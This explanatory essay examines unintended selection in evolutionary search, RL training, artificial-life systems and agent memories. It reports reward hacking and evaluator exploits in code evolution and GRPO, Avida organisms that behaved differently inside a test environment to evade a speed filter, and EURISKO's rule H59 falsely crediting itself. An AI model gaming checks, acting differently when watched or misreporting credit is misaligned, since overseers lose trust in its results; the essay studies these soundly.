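Given the same number of tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5 per cent or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of task and method, and did slightly worse in one. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution's best score was 23 to 28 per cent higher. The Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think that repeatedly improving a good program helps on this problem, while a fresh attempt does almost as well on the others.

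Once the researchers had removed the exploits, evolution's average advantage was 9 per cent with equal numbers of programs and 7 per cent with equal tokens, a smaller difference than the paper's title might suggest. The largest correction came from the program that scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. It had made one method look five times as good as independent sampling, but without such programs that method's advantage was 2 per cent.

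The size of the advantage also depends on the language model. When the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash on the three non-mathematical tasks, evolution was on average 30 per cent ahead with the same number of tokens. In the main comparison, evolution's scores were still rising when the sampling budget ran out, so a longer test might have favoured it. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) also found that simple methods often did about as well as elaborate evolutionary ones, and warns that apparent gains can come from expert knowledge built into the set-up.

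### Exploits without evolution

Reinforcement learning for code also relies on automatic tests, which wrong code can often pass. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write deliberately wrong fixes for 49 real software bugs. A fix counted as an exploit if it passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix on at least one input. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 of the 49 bugs, or 22.4 per cent. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28 or 29 in each of three attempts. The exploit rate therefore depends on the model searching for flaws as well as on the tests.

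These models were told to cheat, so the figures show how often cheating was possible, not how often models ordinarily do it. Rajan also examined 873 solutions from a coding model's training data, all of which had passed their tests. A language model judged 60 of them (6.9 per cent) to be wrong, including one with code that recognized the exact test case and skipped it. Two reviews by different models agreed that 56 solutions were wrong, and 92 were marked wrong in at least one review, but no human checked the labels.

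*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested language models on tool-use tasks, without any evolutionary search. Overall exploit rates ranged from zero for two Claude models to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, the model from which it was trained using reinforcement learning. V3's rate was 0.6 per cent, which suggests that the extra training encouraged exploits, though the comparison covers only one family of models. The survey also advises against combining exploit rates from different studies, because the studies count different things and give models different opportunities to cheat.

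*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tracks how exploits spread through a model's answers during GRPO. The model answered mathematics problems, and another language model judged whether the answers were correct. Some judges accept meaningless answers, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". The model gave such answers only 19 times in 174,760 on its own, so the researchers first trained it to give 14 kinds of them occasionally.

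An exploit became established in 12 of the 36 main training runs. Because the researchers had planted the exploits, this isn't a natural rate, and three control runs without planted exploits had none. What the experiment does show is which exploit spreads first. Lyu and colleagues calculated how many rewards each exploit should earn per training step at the start:

rewards per step = answers per step × chance of giving the exploit × chance that the judge accepts it

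With 256 answers per step, an exploit that appears in 2 per cent of answers and fools the judge 60 per cent of the time earns about three rewards per step. In all 12 runs, the first exploit to become established was the one with the most rewards per step. The exploit with the highest acceptance rate came first in only six runs. A flaw in an evaluator therefore matters little until the search produces something that exploits it.

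All 12 cases occurred on hard problems. GRPO compares eight answers to the same problem, and on a hard problem the exploit may be the only answer that earns a reward, which gives it a large effect on training. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) reports similar behavior in models learning to do machine-learning tasks. Smaller models in particular made little progress on difficult tasks, and some submitted a shuffled copy of the sample answer file. Exploits are therefore not limited to the most capable models.

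In some of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second exploit that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first. GRPO has no population of networks to copy, but each reward makes the same kind of answer more likely, so one exploit can still spread and displace another.

Large training runs have such problems too. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of training tasks during one reinforcement learning run. Some of the tasks leaked their answers, and others were broken.

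Finding exploits requires a flawed evaluator and a strong enough search, but the search does not have to be evolutionary. It is harder to say whether evolution finds more exploits than gradient-based methods do. A fair test would run both against the same flawed evaluator with the same amount of computation. Qiu and colleagues' experiment with short answers comes close to this, but it was too small to settle the question.

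### What copying adds

Even independent guesses will find a rare exploit if there are enough of them. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 random candidates contains an exploit. The chance that 50,000 independent candidates include at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ 0.993

or 99.3 per cent. If the exploit gives the highest score, anyone who simply keeps the best candidate will almost certainly choose it. But only about five of the 50,000 candidates will contain it, so a researcher who notices the problem can delete those five and still choose from the rest.

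Copying makes this much harder. Suppose that in a population of 1,024, each candidate in the better half leaves two copies and the others leave none. If one candidate has an exploit that gives it a higher score than all the others, the next generation will have two copies of it and the one after that will have four. After ten generations, all 1,024 candidates will be copies of it.

The first calculation assumes the candidates are independent and equally likely to contain the exploit. Programs from one language model may share habits, so an exploit could be far more common on some tasks and absent on others. The second assumes that offspring always inherit the exploit and that nothing protects lower-scoring candidates. If each offspring has a 10 per cent chance of losing the exploit, it will usually spread to about 90 per cent of the population in 12 generations and stay there. If that chance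 is above 50 per cent, the lineage will tend to die out. Islands and grids like AlphaEvolve's can also slow or stop the exploit's spread.

Copying can also build an exploit in stages. If an exploit needs two changes, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000, both will appear together in only 1 in 100 million independent candidates, so 50,000 attempts would have a 0.05 per cent chance of finding it. But if the first change raises the score by itself, copies of the candidate that has it can fill the population. With 1,024 new candidates in each generation, the second change will appear after about ten more generations on average. Gradient-based reinforcement learning has a similar advantage over independent guessing, because it builds on behaviour that has already earned rewards.

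Oved and colleagues saw an exploit nearly take over some runs on transaction scheduling. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produced. In three of the 120 runs on that task, the exploit filled the entire top of the archive, and the researchers excluded those runs from their corrected comparison.

But an exploit doesn't always prevent progress. In the circle-packing experiments by Ishibashi and colleagues, the best valid answer was 2.63599 both with and without screening, even though exploits in the unscreened runs scored over 10 billion. Their system chose 30 per cent of parents from the lower-scoring four-fifths of the population, which may have kept valid programs in use.

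## What has evolved in these systems that nobody selected for?

The exploits described so far raised a score that the designers had chosen. Other traits have spread without raising any score, because selection can act on anything that affects how many working copies a unit leaves. Sometimes selection also acted on a unit the designers had not planned, as when they wanted a good program but selection favoured individual rules inside it.

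### Code that does nothing

Early users of genetic programming noticed that their programs kept growing from one generation to the next. This growth, called bloat, eventually made the search extremely slow because the programs took so long to run. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers could delete much of the code without changing what the programs did.

The program x + (x × x), which appeared in the earlier example of crossover, can be extended to

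x + (x × x) + (x − x) × B

Here B is any branch of code. Since x − x is always zero, the program gives the same answers whether B is a single number or a thousand operations. Offspring inherit B along with the rest of the program.

Code that doesn't affect a program's answers can still affect how well the program's lineage survives, because crossover and mutation usually cut a program at a random point. Suppose a program has 10 active nodes (the operations and values that affect its answers) and a cut at any of them ruins it. A random cut then ruins the program half the time if it has 20 nodes in total, but only a tenth of the time if it has 100.

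If the two programs have the same score, they leave the same number of offspring on average. But 90 per cent of the larger program's offspring still work, compared with 50 per cent of the smaller one's, so its working lineage grows 1.8 times as fast. If both lineages start with the same number of programs and those programs keep their lengths, the larger ones will outnumber the smaller ones by about 19 to 1 after five generations. Program size and number of offspring have no covariance in the first generation. The larger program's advantage appears among the grandchildren, because broken offspring seldom become parents.

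Lehman and colleagues present this protection as the solution to the mystery. Other researchers have proposed causes that don't depend on it:

- A new branch inserted into inactive code can be any size without doing harm, but the branch it replaces can't be larger than the inactive region. Harmless changes therefore tend to add more code than they remove.
- Far more large programs than small ones give any particular set of answers, so a search that wanders among equally good programs will tend to drift towards larger ones.
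- Crossover makes some programs too small to do the task, and selection removes them. In the earlier example, two programs of three nodes each produced one of five nodes, which was correct, and one of a single node, which had a large error. The average size stayed at three, but keeping only the better offspring would raise it to five.

In experiments where the computer picks parents at random, ignoring their scores, swapping branches through crossover leaves the average size roughly unchanged. Crossover alone therefore doesn't cause the growth, but all four explanations are consistent with that result.

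Terence Soule and James Foster tested protection more directly in the 1990s by keeping the parent whenever its offspring scored worse. A lineage then loses little from a harmful cut, so inactive code is of little use as protection. Growth slowed but did not stop, and they attributed the remaining growth to the fact that a change can remove only so much code before it does harm. In 2000, Sean Luke prevented one kind of inactive code from spreading and found that programs grew even faster. He argued that such code was a result of growth rather than its cause.

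In runs of up to 600 generations on two simple problems, some programs grew to around a million nodes, so large that crossover hardly ever disrupted them. On the problem with a limited set of possible scores, the population then became nearly uniform in performance, and growth slowed. This would be expected if growth depends on differences in score, because selection has no effect among programs that score the same. Protection from crossover is probably one of several causes of bloat, and its importance may vary with how a system cuts and joins its programs.

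Bloat wastes computing time and makes improvement harder, because more of the changes to a program have no effect. A population can become very good at preserving its current abilities but very slow to gain new ones. Engineers usually control bloat with a maximum program size or a penalty for length.

Lehman and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which researchers let the mutation rate evolve, expecting better results, and it fell to zero. Most mutations are harmful, so a lineage with fewer does better at first, but a lineage with none can no longer adapt. The rate did not collapse when the researchers used methods that put less weight on short-term gains. Population-based training lowers learning rates too early for much the same reason. Evolution strategies also favour networks that tolerate noise.

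### Traits that selection failed to remove

An unplanned trait can persist even if it does nothing for its carriers. Some of Peter Krcah's simulated swimmers had a small fin on their backs with no obvious use. The fin started as a large random block added early in their evolution. Mutations could shrink or move a body part but never delete it. When the block began to get in the way, selection reduced it to the smallest size allowed and moved it to where it did the least harm.

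In another case, a harmful trait lasted because it was tied to a useful one. Researchers using Aevol, a simulation of evolving genomes, let digital organisms secrete a substance that helped all their neighbours but harmed the organism that made it. They first kept the harm small so that secretion would evolve, then increased it. Most populations quickly lost the secretion genes, but some kept them, even when the researchers repeated the second stage many times from the same starting population.

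In the populations that kept secreting, the secretion genes often overlapped with genes essential for metabolism, so a mutation that stopped secretion would usually damage metabolism too. This is a stronger form of hitchhiking than a useless line in a winning program, because a later mutation can easily delete the line but can't easily separate the overlapping genes.

A detail of the copying process can also change what offspring inherit. In Avida, a widely used system of self-copying programs, some populations had genomes about twice as long as the original 50 instructions. The usual copying loop copies one instruction, then checks whether it has reached the end of the genome. A mutation had added a second copy instruction, so the loop checked only after every two instructions. In a genome of 51 instructions, it would check after 50 and 52, miss the end, and copy the genome again, stopping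 at 102. The researchers learned of the doubling only when reviewers pointed out the odd pattern. Lehman and colleagues explain how the doubling happened, but not whether the longer programs had any advantage.

These cases need different remedies from an ordinary exploit. Selection already opposed Krcah's fin, so changing the score would not have removed it, but letting mutations delete body parts probably would have.

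### Parasites in Tierra

Tierra, Avida's best-known predecessor, had no score. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes it as a simulated computer whose memory holds a population of self-copying programs, which he calls creatures. He wrote the first creature by hand. It had 80 instructions and could only copy itself.

In most runs, the memory had room for 60,000 instructions. Creatures took turns receiving small slices of processor time. Once the memory was about 80 per cent full, a part of the system called the reaper began deleting creatures, mostly old ones and those whose instructions caused errors. Random changes to the code created variation. Creatures could read and run each other's code but not overwrite it.

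That last permission made parasites possible. Creatures locate parts of their code by short patterns of marker instructions rather than by numerical addresses. In the original creature, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying code and 1110 marks the end of the whole program. A single mutation can turn the first pattern into the second. The parasite then arises in three steps:

1. The mutated creature finds the false end marker and calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80.
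2. It makes an offspring with only the first 45 instructions, which don't include the copying code.
3. When the offspring needs to copy itself, the system searches nearby memory for the pattern 1100. If a complete creature is close enough, the offspring runs that creature's copying code on its own 45 instructions.

The false marker is among those 45 instructions, so later offspring inherit it. Selection acts on the whole creature, and the parasite has an advantage because it has fewer instructions to copy. Ray could set the system to give more processor time per instruction to small creatures or to large ones, and the parasite outcompeted its host when he favoured small ones.

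The parasite doesn't directly damage its host, but the two compete for space. If hosts become rare, most parasites are too far from any copying code to find it. Their failed searches count as errors, which move them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover as the parasites die. Ray put the two types together with mutation switched off and found that their numbers rose and fell in cycles, like those of predators and prey.

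With mutation on, further types appeared.

| Creature | Instructions | How it copies itself |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | Runs its own copying code |
| First parasite | 45 | Runs the copying code of a nearby host |
| Resistant host | 79 | Runs its own code, and the first parasite soon dies out beside it |
| Later parasite | 51 | Uses hosts that resist the first parasite |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Runs its own code and also takes over the processors of parasites |
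| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Needs similar creatures next to it |
| Cheater | 27 | Takes over processors as they pass between social creatures |

When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code kept control of the parasite's processor and replaced the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the processor made copies of the hyper-parasite. In those runs, this drove parasites to extinction without any action by Ray.

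The remaining creatures were closely related and often lay next to one another. Some became shorter by relying on a neighbour to pass control back to them, which worked as long as the neighbour was similar. The cheaters then invaded by sitting between two such creatures and keeping the processor time.

Parasites sometimes helped preserve variety. Ray started one run with 20 sizes of host, and after 30 million instructions only eight remained. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite. He compares the parasite to a keystone species, whose presence keeps other species from being squeezed out.

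Accumulation could also fail, and in two long runs the population died out. The average creature had grown about tenfold while the mutation rate stayed the same, so each copy contained many more errors. Ray suggests that the genomes may have "melted", as happens when a population passes the error threshold described by Arthur.

Ray did not select for parasites, but he made choices that allowed them to appear. He designed a language of only 32 instructions that could survive many mutations, and he let creatures run one another's code, which this kind of parasitism requires. He also ran the creatures on a simulated computer, partly because programs evolving in real machine code might become viruses that were hard to eradicate.

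The evidence for the parasites is good, because Ray explains the mutation that produced the first one and tested it alongside its host. Lehman and colleagues add that Ray expected to spend years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing. These details depend on Ray's own account.

Competition can produce deception even when researchers do set a score. Sara Mitri and colleagues evolved small robots to find food and avoid poison, and gave them blue lights they could switch on. In some runs, robots came to treat blue light as a sign of food, and competing robots then evolved to shine it beside poison. Signals were not part of the score, but a robot could still gain an advantage by misleading a competitor.

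### Organisms that stopped copying during a test

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, worked against selection more directly when he studied how populations adapt to high mutation rates. Organisms in Avida that perform small computing tasks get faster processing, which lets them copy themselves faster. To separate tolerance of mutations from the benefits of these tasks, Ofria tried to prevent any increase in copying speed.

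His system paused whenever a mutation occurred and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying speeds stayed constant at first, as he had planned, but later began to rise.

The test environment always gave organisms the same inputs, while inputs in the main environment varied. Organisms had evolved code that stopped their copying when the test inputs appeared, so they seemed not to copy themselves during the test but copied faster than their ancestors once outside it.

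Ofria meant to eliminate mutants that copied themselves faster, but his test deleted only those that were faster on the inputs it used. An inherited instruction that made copying depend on the inputs could therefore let a lineage keep a speed gain that the test would otherwise have removed. No organism needed to know it was being tested for this to happen.

He then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but speeds still rose. Some organisms used the random inputs to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of not performing it during the test. If it passed, it could benefit from the task afterwards.

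A filter like this fails if even one such mutant gets through. If ten mutants appear independently and each has a 50 per cent chance of passing, the chance that the test catches all ten is 1 in 1,024. Exact copies of a mutant that passed would not trigger the test again, because the system paused only for new mutations.

Ofria finally stopped the increase by tracking copying speeds along each lineage while the organisms ran. The system deleted any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This worked because the system no longer measured organisms in a separate environment or relied on one brief sample of their behaviour.

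This account is Ofria's own, from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, and it doesn't include copying speeds, the number of runs or any of the organisms' code.

### A rule that took credit for discoveries

In the examples so far, the competing units have been whole programs or creatures. Many rules within a single program can also compete for influence, though its designer may care only about how well they work together.

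Douglas Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes one such system, a program of the same name that searched for new ideas in several fields, including mathematics, chip design and a game about fleets of warships. The program used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide what to try next. It stored them in the same form as other concepts, so heuristics could also create and alter heuristics.

Each concept had a number called its worth, with a maximum of 1,000. The writer George Johnson describes an energy gun in the fleet game whose worth fell from 500 to 100 as EURISKO found that armour protected ships against it. Each concept also recorded its creator. At first this was always Lenat, but as EURISKO ran, more and more entries named the heuristic responsible.

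EURISKO could give heuristics credit for useful results, and one of them, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues could not see why. When they monitored H59, they found that whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Lenat writes that this kind of cheating was particularly hard to prevent. The rules had full access to EURISKO's code, so they could reach any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the system could not change it.

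It is less clear that H59 evolved by selection. EURISKO did have something like reproduction, because one heuristic recommended making more general versions of any rule that had often succeeded. In one case, EURISKO copied a rule called H12 and replaced an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was no more useful, so EURISKO deleted it. EURISKO could have made modified copies of a rule with undeserved credit in the same way, but Lenat mentions only H59's rising worth, not any copies of it. Lenat wrote the program, and his account is short and doesn't include the rule's text, so outsiders can't check the details from it.

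Lenat gives another example, a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. It was one of the first heuristics EURISKO deleted. A rule that leads to its own deletion won't last long, whether or not its advice is good.

### Paying rules for what they add

John Holland's classifier systems, developed from the 1970s, made evolution among rules explicit. A classifier system contains many "if this, do that" rules, each with a number called its strength. Rules that match the current situation bid part of their strength for the chance to act. The winners pass their bids to the rules that set up the situation, so a reward at the end of a task gradually reaches the rules that acted earlier. From time to time, a genetic algorithm copies and recombines strong rules and deletes weak ones.

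Lewontin's conditions can then hold for individual rules, but a rule may gain strength without helping the system. Suppose every rule that is active when the task succeeds receives 100 points. One rule opens a door, while another matches the same situation and does nothing. Both become equally strong, so the genetic algorithm copies them equally often. If copies of the idle rule displace the one that opens the door, the rewards stop for both. Researchers call such rules parasitic. Like the particles in Lewontin's mould, they can spread within a system they harm.

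Dividing the reward reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose active rules share the 100 points equally and each gives up 10 to take part. One useful rule alone would gain 90. Idle rules can keep joining at a gain until there are ten rules in all, when each receives 10 points and gives up 10. The useful rule then has no advantage over the other nine.

Eric Baum designed his Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, in the late 1990s to avoid this kind of freeloading. It consists of small programs called agents, which bid in an auction for control of the task. The highest bidder pays the current owner, acts, keeps any reward and then sells control to the next bidder. Successful agents can have offspring, while agents that lose their money disappear.

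Baum relied on two rules. Only one agent owns the task at a time, so others can't collect a reward just by being active. Trades between agents also can't create money, so an agent can't pay itself as H59 in effect did.

For example, suppose finishing a stack of blocks earns 10 units. One agent buys control for 2, moves a block out of the way, and sells control for 6. The buyer finishes the stack and collects 10. Each agent profits by 4. An idle agent that buys control for 6 adds no value, so it should be able to resell control for only about 6. It could still profit if another agent overpaid, but that buyer would lose money and, if it kept overpaying, would eventually disappear.

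Baum and Igor Durdanovic reported in 2000 that a population starting from random code learned to solve almost all of their block-stacking problems with stacks 200 high. They said competing methods could handle stacks of at most eight. They compared whole systems, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the rules about ownership and money.

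## Could selection start inside an AI system that nobody built to evolve?

The programmers of EURISKO and of classifier systems meant their rules to change and compete. Many current AI systems copy things for more ordinary reasons. For example, a company may run thousands of copies of one agent, a language model that works through a task in steps using tools such as a web browser or a file system. The company may also let the copies keep notes for later sessions and send one another messages. Evolution can start in such a system without anyone intending it, but only if Lewontin's conditions hold.

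The table applies these conditions to four candidates inside an AI system and to the possible answers of a model in training. "Unmeasured" means the condition could hold in a given system, but someone would have to measure it there.

| Possible unit | Variation | Heredity | Copying depends on the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one agent | Absent in the weights, possible in instructions and notes | Holds | Unmeasured |
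| Notes and skills (saved procedures) that agents rewrite | Holds | Holds if new notes reuse old ones, but its strength is unmeasured | Unmeasured |
| Messages between agents | Holds | Shown in small networks, unmeasured in language models | Shown in small networks, unmeasured in language models |
| Parts of a network under gradient descent | Holds | Absent, because parts persist without leaving offspring | Absent |
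| A model's possible answers during reinforcement learning | Holds | An answer keeps its traits but has no offspring | Measured, as changes in probability |

### How a useless note could spread

Stored notes are the easiest case to imagine. In a hypothetical example, a team of agents shares a store of 1,000 notes. Ten of them end with advice to copy the note into every new summary, which doesn't help with any task. The agents rewrite the store each week, dropping some notes and copying others, and the total stays at 1,000. A note with the advice leaves 1.5 times as many copies as a note without it.

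At the start there is one note with the advice for every 99 without it, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.5 each week. The two kinds are therefore equally common after

ln 99 / ln 1.5 ≈ 11.3 weeks

| Week | Share of notes with the advice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 4 | 5% |
| 8 | 21% |
| 11 | 47% |
| 12 | 57% |
| 16 | 87% |

The change is easy to miss at first because the share rises by only half a percentage point in the first week, compared with about ten points a week near the halfway mark.

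The spread would be easy to stop. If the agents lost the advice in a third of its copies, a note with the advice would leave 1.5 × 2/3 = 1 copy that still had it for every copy of an ordinary note, so it would have no advantage. A reviewer who deleted a third of the copies with the advice every week would have the same effect. Engineers could also restore the original store every four weeks, so that the advice never got much beyond 5 per cent. Selection or resetting from outside can outweigh selection inside the store, even if nobody knows why the note spreads.

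Selection among whole teams is a weaker safeguard. If a company shuts down teams that perform badly, it selects against notes that do serious harm, much as selection among moulds opposes the harmful particle in Lewontin's example. But a note that only wastes a little space might never make a team perform badly enough to be shut down.

### What happens in real agent memories

In *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026) argue that some of the memories AI agents store already have a form of heredity. They call a memory heritable if it lasts long enough for an agent to reload it, influences what the agent does, and can reach later agents or versions of the system. In their view, every system with lasting memory has some rule for which memories survive, even if its designers never chose one.

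They describe four kinds of rule. A system can keep whatever its agents write, apply principles written by people, keep what does well on a measurable test, or ask a person to approve each shared note. The first is the most open to unintended selection, because nothing filters out notes that spread well but are useless or false.

Cuadros and colleagues document only one system, in which an automatic memory file kept three false but plausible entries until an audit found them. They give no rate of false entries because nobody counted all the earlier entries. They also don't report that the false entries left more copies than true ones, so the case shows that errors can persist but not that selection favoured them.

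Human approval did not prevent every error either. After the team introduced it, an agent made up an analysis of a source it had not read. The team recorded the failure and responded with a rule that agents should abstain when they don't know.

Other systems use an automatic score to decide what to delete. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a memory with limited space that holds summaries of past tasks. When it is full, the program deletes the summaries with the lowest scores. One version of the score is higher for summaries that are successful, specific and often retrieved, and lower for those that are old, unused, redundant or failed.

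Rewarding frequent retrieval could protect a memory whose wording matches many searches, even if it doesn't help. But the penalty for redundancy discourages copying, because a memory's score would fall if the store filled with near-identical copies of it. The score affects only how long a memory survives. A memory would reproduce only if an agent read it and put some of its content into a new summary.

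### Identical agents and shared training

Selection normally can't change the weights of copied agents, although the copies look like a more obvious population than notes. Copying a file of weights is normally exact, so a thousand copies have no variance in their weights. By the Price equation, selection then has no effect on those weights, however unequally the copies multiply. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, also stresses that a model that copies its own file replicates without evolving.

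Agents with the same weights can still have different instructions, tools or notes. If a company copies its most successful agents together with their notes, the notes can evolve while the weights stay the same.

The parts of a single network vary, but gradient descent doesn't copy them. Suppose two groups of connections both help a network recognize cats, and the first helps more. Training may strengthen the first group and weaken the second, because every weight moves in the direction that lowers the same total error. The first group then has more influence, but training hasn't copied it. Similar groups may form elsewhere because the same examples shape them, but they don't descend from the first group, so this isn't heredity. The competing routes that Fernando and colleagues studied came closer to reproduction, but the researchers set up that contest deliberately.

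*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It classes gradient descent within one training run as "developmental optimisation" and treats whole trained models and their successors as what evolves. Reproduction then means fine-tuning a model, training a new one on its outputs, or building the next generation from it.

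In 2023, AI researcher Quintin Pope raised a related objection to comparing AI training with human evolution. Evolution changes genes, which influence how a brain learns but don't store what it learns during a lifetime, whereas gradient descent directly changes the weights that store what a network has learned. This is a good reason not to predict the results of training from human evolution. It applies less to selection among notes and messages, which agents can go on copying after training ends.

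A trained network may also run its own search. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, called such a network a mesa-optimizer and warned that its goal might differ from the one its training rewarded. For example, a network that plays chess might compare several moves internally and choose the best. This would be optimization but not evolution, because the moves would not leave altered copies of themselves. A network could in principle run an evolutionary search internally if it kept several plans and made altered copies of the better ones. However, evidence that a network pursues a goal is not evidence that it does this.

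### Selection among a model's answers

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat a model's possible answers during reinforcement learning as a population. In place of relative fitness they use

ω = probability of an answer after an update / probability before it

An answer whose probability rises from 2 to 3 per cent has an ω of 1.5. A text has the same traits whichever version of the model produces it, so the change in how common a trait is equals the covariance between ω and that trait, as it does with exact copying.

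Soubki and colleagues tested this on a model with half a billion weights. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggestion from another person, and earned a reward only for correct answers. In some runs the suggestions were usually right, and in others usually wrong. The researchers then tested the models on questions with wrong suggestions.

When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. When 10 or 25 per cent were right, or training included no suggestions, a wrong suggestion had almost no effect by the end of training. The estimated covariances, added up over 100 updates, came within 3.3 percentage points of the directly measured change.

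They call this trait hitchhiking, because the reward didn't depend on following suggestions. But in a question with four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is right twice as often as a random guess, so following it would have helped a weak model earn rewards. That makes the trait a weaker example of hitchhiking than the useless line of code in a winning program. The researchers also ran a simulation in which a trait tended to accompany good answers without improving them, and that trait became more common too.

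The researchers repeated the measurement inside a model with two billion weights, tracking 15 features of its internal activity over 20 updates. They made this easier by training only the layers after the one they measured, so a given text always produced the same activity in the measured layer. The predicted and observed changes had a correlation of 0.98. Some agreement was certain because the Price equation is an identity, but the close match shows that a sample of answers is enough to estimate the covariance accurately.

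None of this shows evolution among parts of a network. Training selects among answers in Price's broad sense, but the answers don't form lineages because no answer produces the next one. An answer becomes more frequent because the training program changes the model.

### Replicators that arose without a score

Self-copying programs can arise without anyone designing them. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with 131,072 short random programs. Their system repeatedly joined two randomly chosen programs, ran them as one, and separated them again. The programs could overwrite themselves and their partners, but the system had no fitness function.

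Unlike Tierra and Avida, this system began without a replicator, yet self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. Once a program could copy itself over its partners, all the conditions for selection held.

However, replicators don't always arise in such systems. The researchers saw them appear in several programming languages but not in one called SUBLEQ, although self-copying programs are possible there. The shortest that people have written in languages like SUBLEQ are much longer than the replicators that appeared in the other languages, which would make them harder to find by chance.

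The 2024 study attributed most of the replicators to interactions between programs. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with two of the same authors, cast doubt on this by testing programs directly for self-copying instead of waiting for replicators to take over.

| Method | Programs tested before the first replicator, on average |
|---|---|
| Random programs, all characters equally likely | 29 million |
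| Programs interacting in pairs | 5 million |
| Random programs in which about half the characters are instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with more of a character that helps to line up the copy | 94,000 |

A well-chosen kind of random guessing therefore found replicators faster than interaction did. Interaction was still necessary for a takeover, because a program can't overwrite another without interacting with it. When Knierim and colleagues limited the system's ability to build new strings from copied pieces, replicators still appeared but did not take over.

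The same distinction could matter for agents. Something that can copy itself may exist in a system without spreading, and whether it spreads depends partly on whether it can write to places that other agents use. The comparison is loose, though, because these programs run automatically and can copy themselves with a few instructions, while a stored note does nothing until an agent reads and acts on it.

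### Messages that spread between networks

Guttenberg and Rosa (2021), in *Bootstrapping of memetic from genetic evolution via inter-agent selection pressures*, studied copying that depends on a reader. They placed 1,024 small neural networks on a grid. Each network received messages from its neighbours, chose one to attend to, and sent a message of its own. Nobody scored the messages, but a network whose messages attracted more attention was more likely to leave a mutated copy of itself.

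Each message had 30 symbols with two possible values each, so about a billion different messages were possible. Dozens of identical messages at once are therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence. The researchers switched off parts of the system to find out what their spread depended on.

| Version | Most copies of one message | Messages that passed 40 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, three runs | 446 to 496 | 16 to 43 |
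| Fixed networks, all different | 6 | 0 |
| Fixed networks, all identical | 153 | 9 |
| Evolving networks, copied regardless of attention, three runs | 12 to 81 | 0 or 1 |
| Evolving networks without a built-in tendency to repeat messages | 454 | 4 |

Messages spread best when attention to them affected which networks reproduced, because the networks then evolved to carry them better. In one long run, a single message at times made up 94 per cent of all messages, but new messages kept replacing old ones.

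Copies of one language model are most like the fixed, identical networks in the table. The copies don't evolve as they exchange messages, but they respond in similar ways, so if one repeats a message, the others may too. In the version with fixed, identical networks, some messages spread, but the variety of common messages soon stopped growing. That version was run only once, with tiny networks, so the result is at most a reason to look for the same thing in language models.

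Guttenberg and Rosa also had the networks control a simulated walker. The spreading messages neither helped nor harmed the walking. This is weak evidence that such messages are harmless, because the walking had no influence on what the networks sent, and the task didn't require them to cooperate.

### Language models that reproduce

Hintze built small language models, with between about 10,000 and 1.2 million weights, that replicated themselves. Each model wrote out a program that trained a new model to write the same program. Occasional mistakes in the text supplied the variation. In one lineage, a harmless mistake in a comment passed to all 20 of a model's offspring, and then to all 20 offspring of one of those.

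In a population of 100 such models, the proportion of exact copies among a model's offspring rose from 5.5 per cent to 92 per cent in 16 generations. The gain came from two mutations that spread to every working model. The system didn't score copying accuracy, but inaccurate copies usually failed to reproduce.

Selection can destroy the population it acts on. In an earlier population, the system chose parents by how few resources their training used. A mutant that hardly trained at all took 99 of the 100 parent places in one generation. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

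Traits that selection ignored slowly decayed. Hintze gave one lineage 100 facts that had no effect on which models survived. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines that stated these facts had mutated, and the model correctly answered 84 of 100 questions about them.

In another experiment, models copied their own weights with small random changes. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. At the highest rate, most died out because harmful changes built up faster than selection removed them. Twelve survived because, in each, a change to the weights altered the program that the model wrote, so that the instruction to mutate no longer ran. These populations then copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving, much as the mutation rate fell to zero in the older case that Lehman and colleagues describe.

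Exact copying is thus an obstacle at the start, but selection can also lead to it. Software can reduce its copying errors to zero, which bacteria and other organisms can't do.

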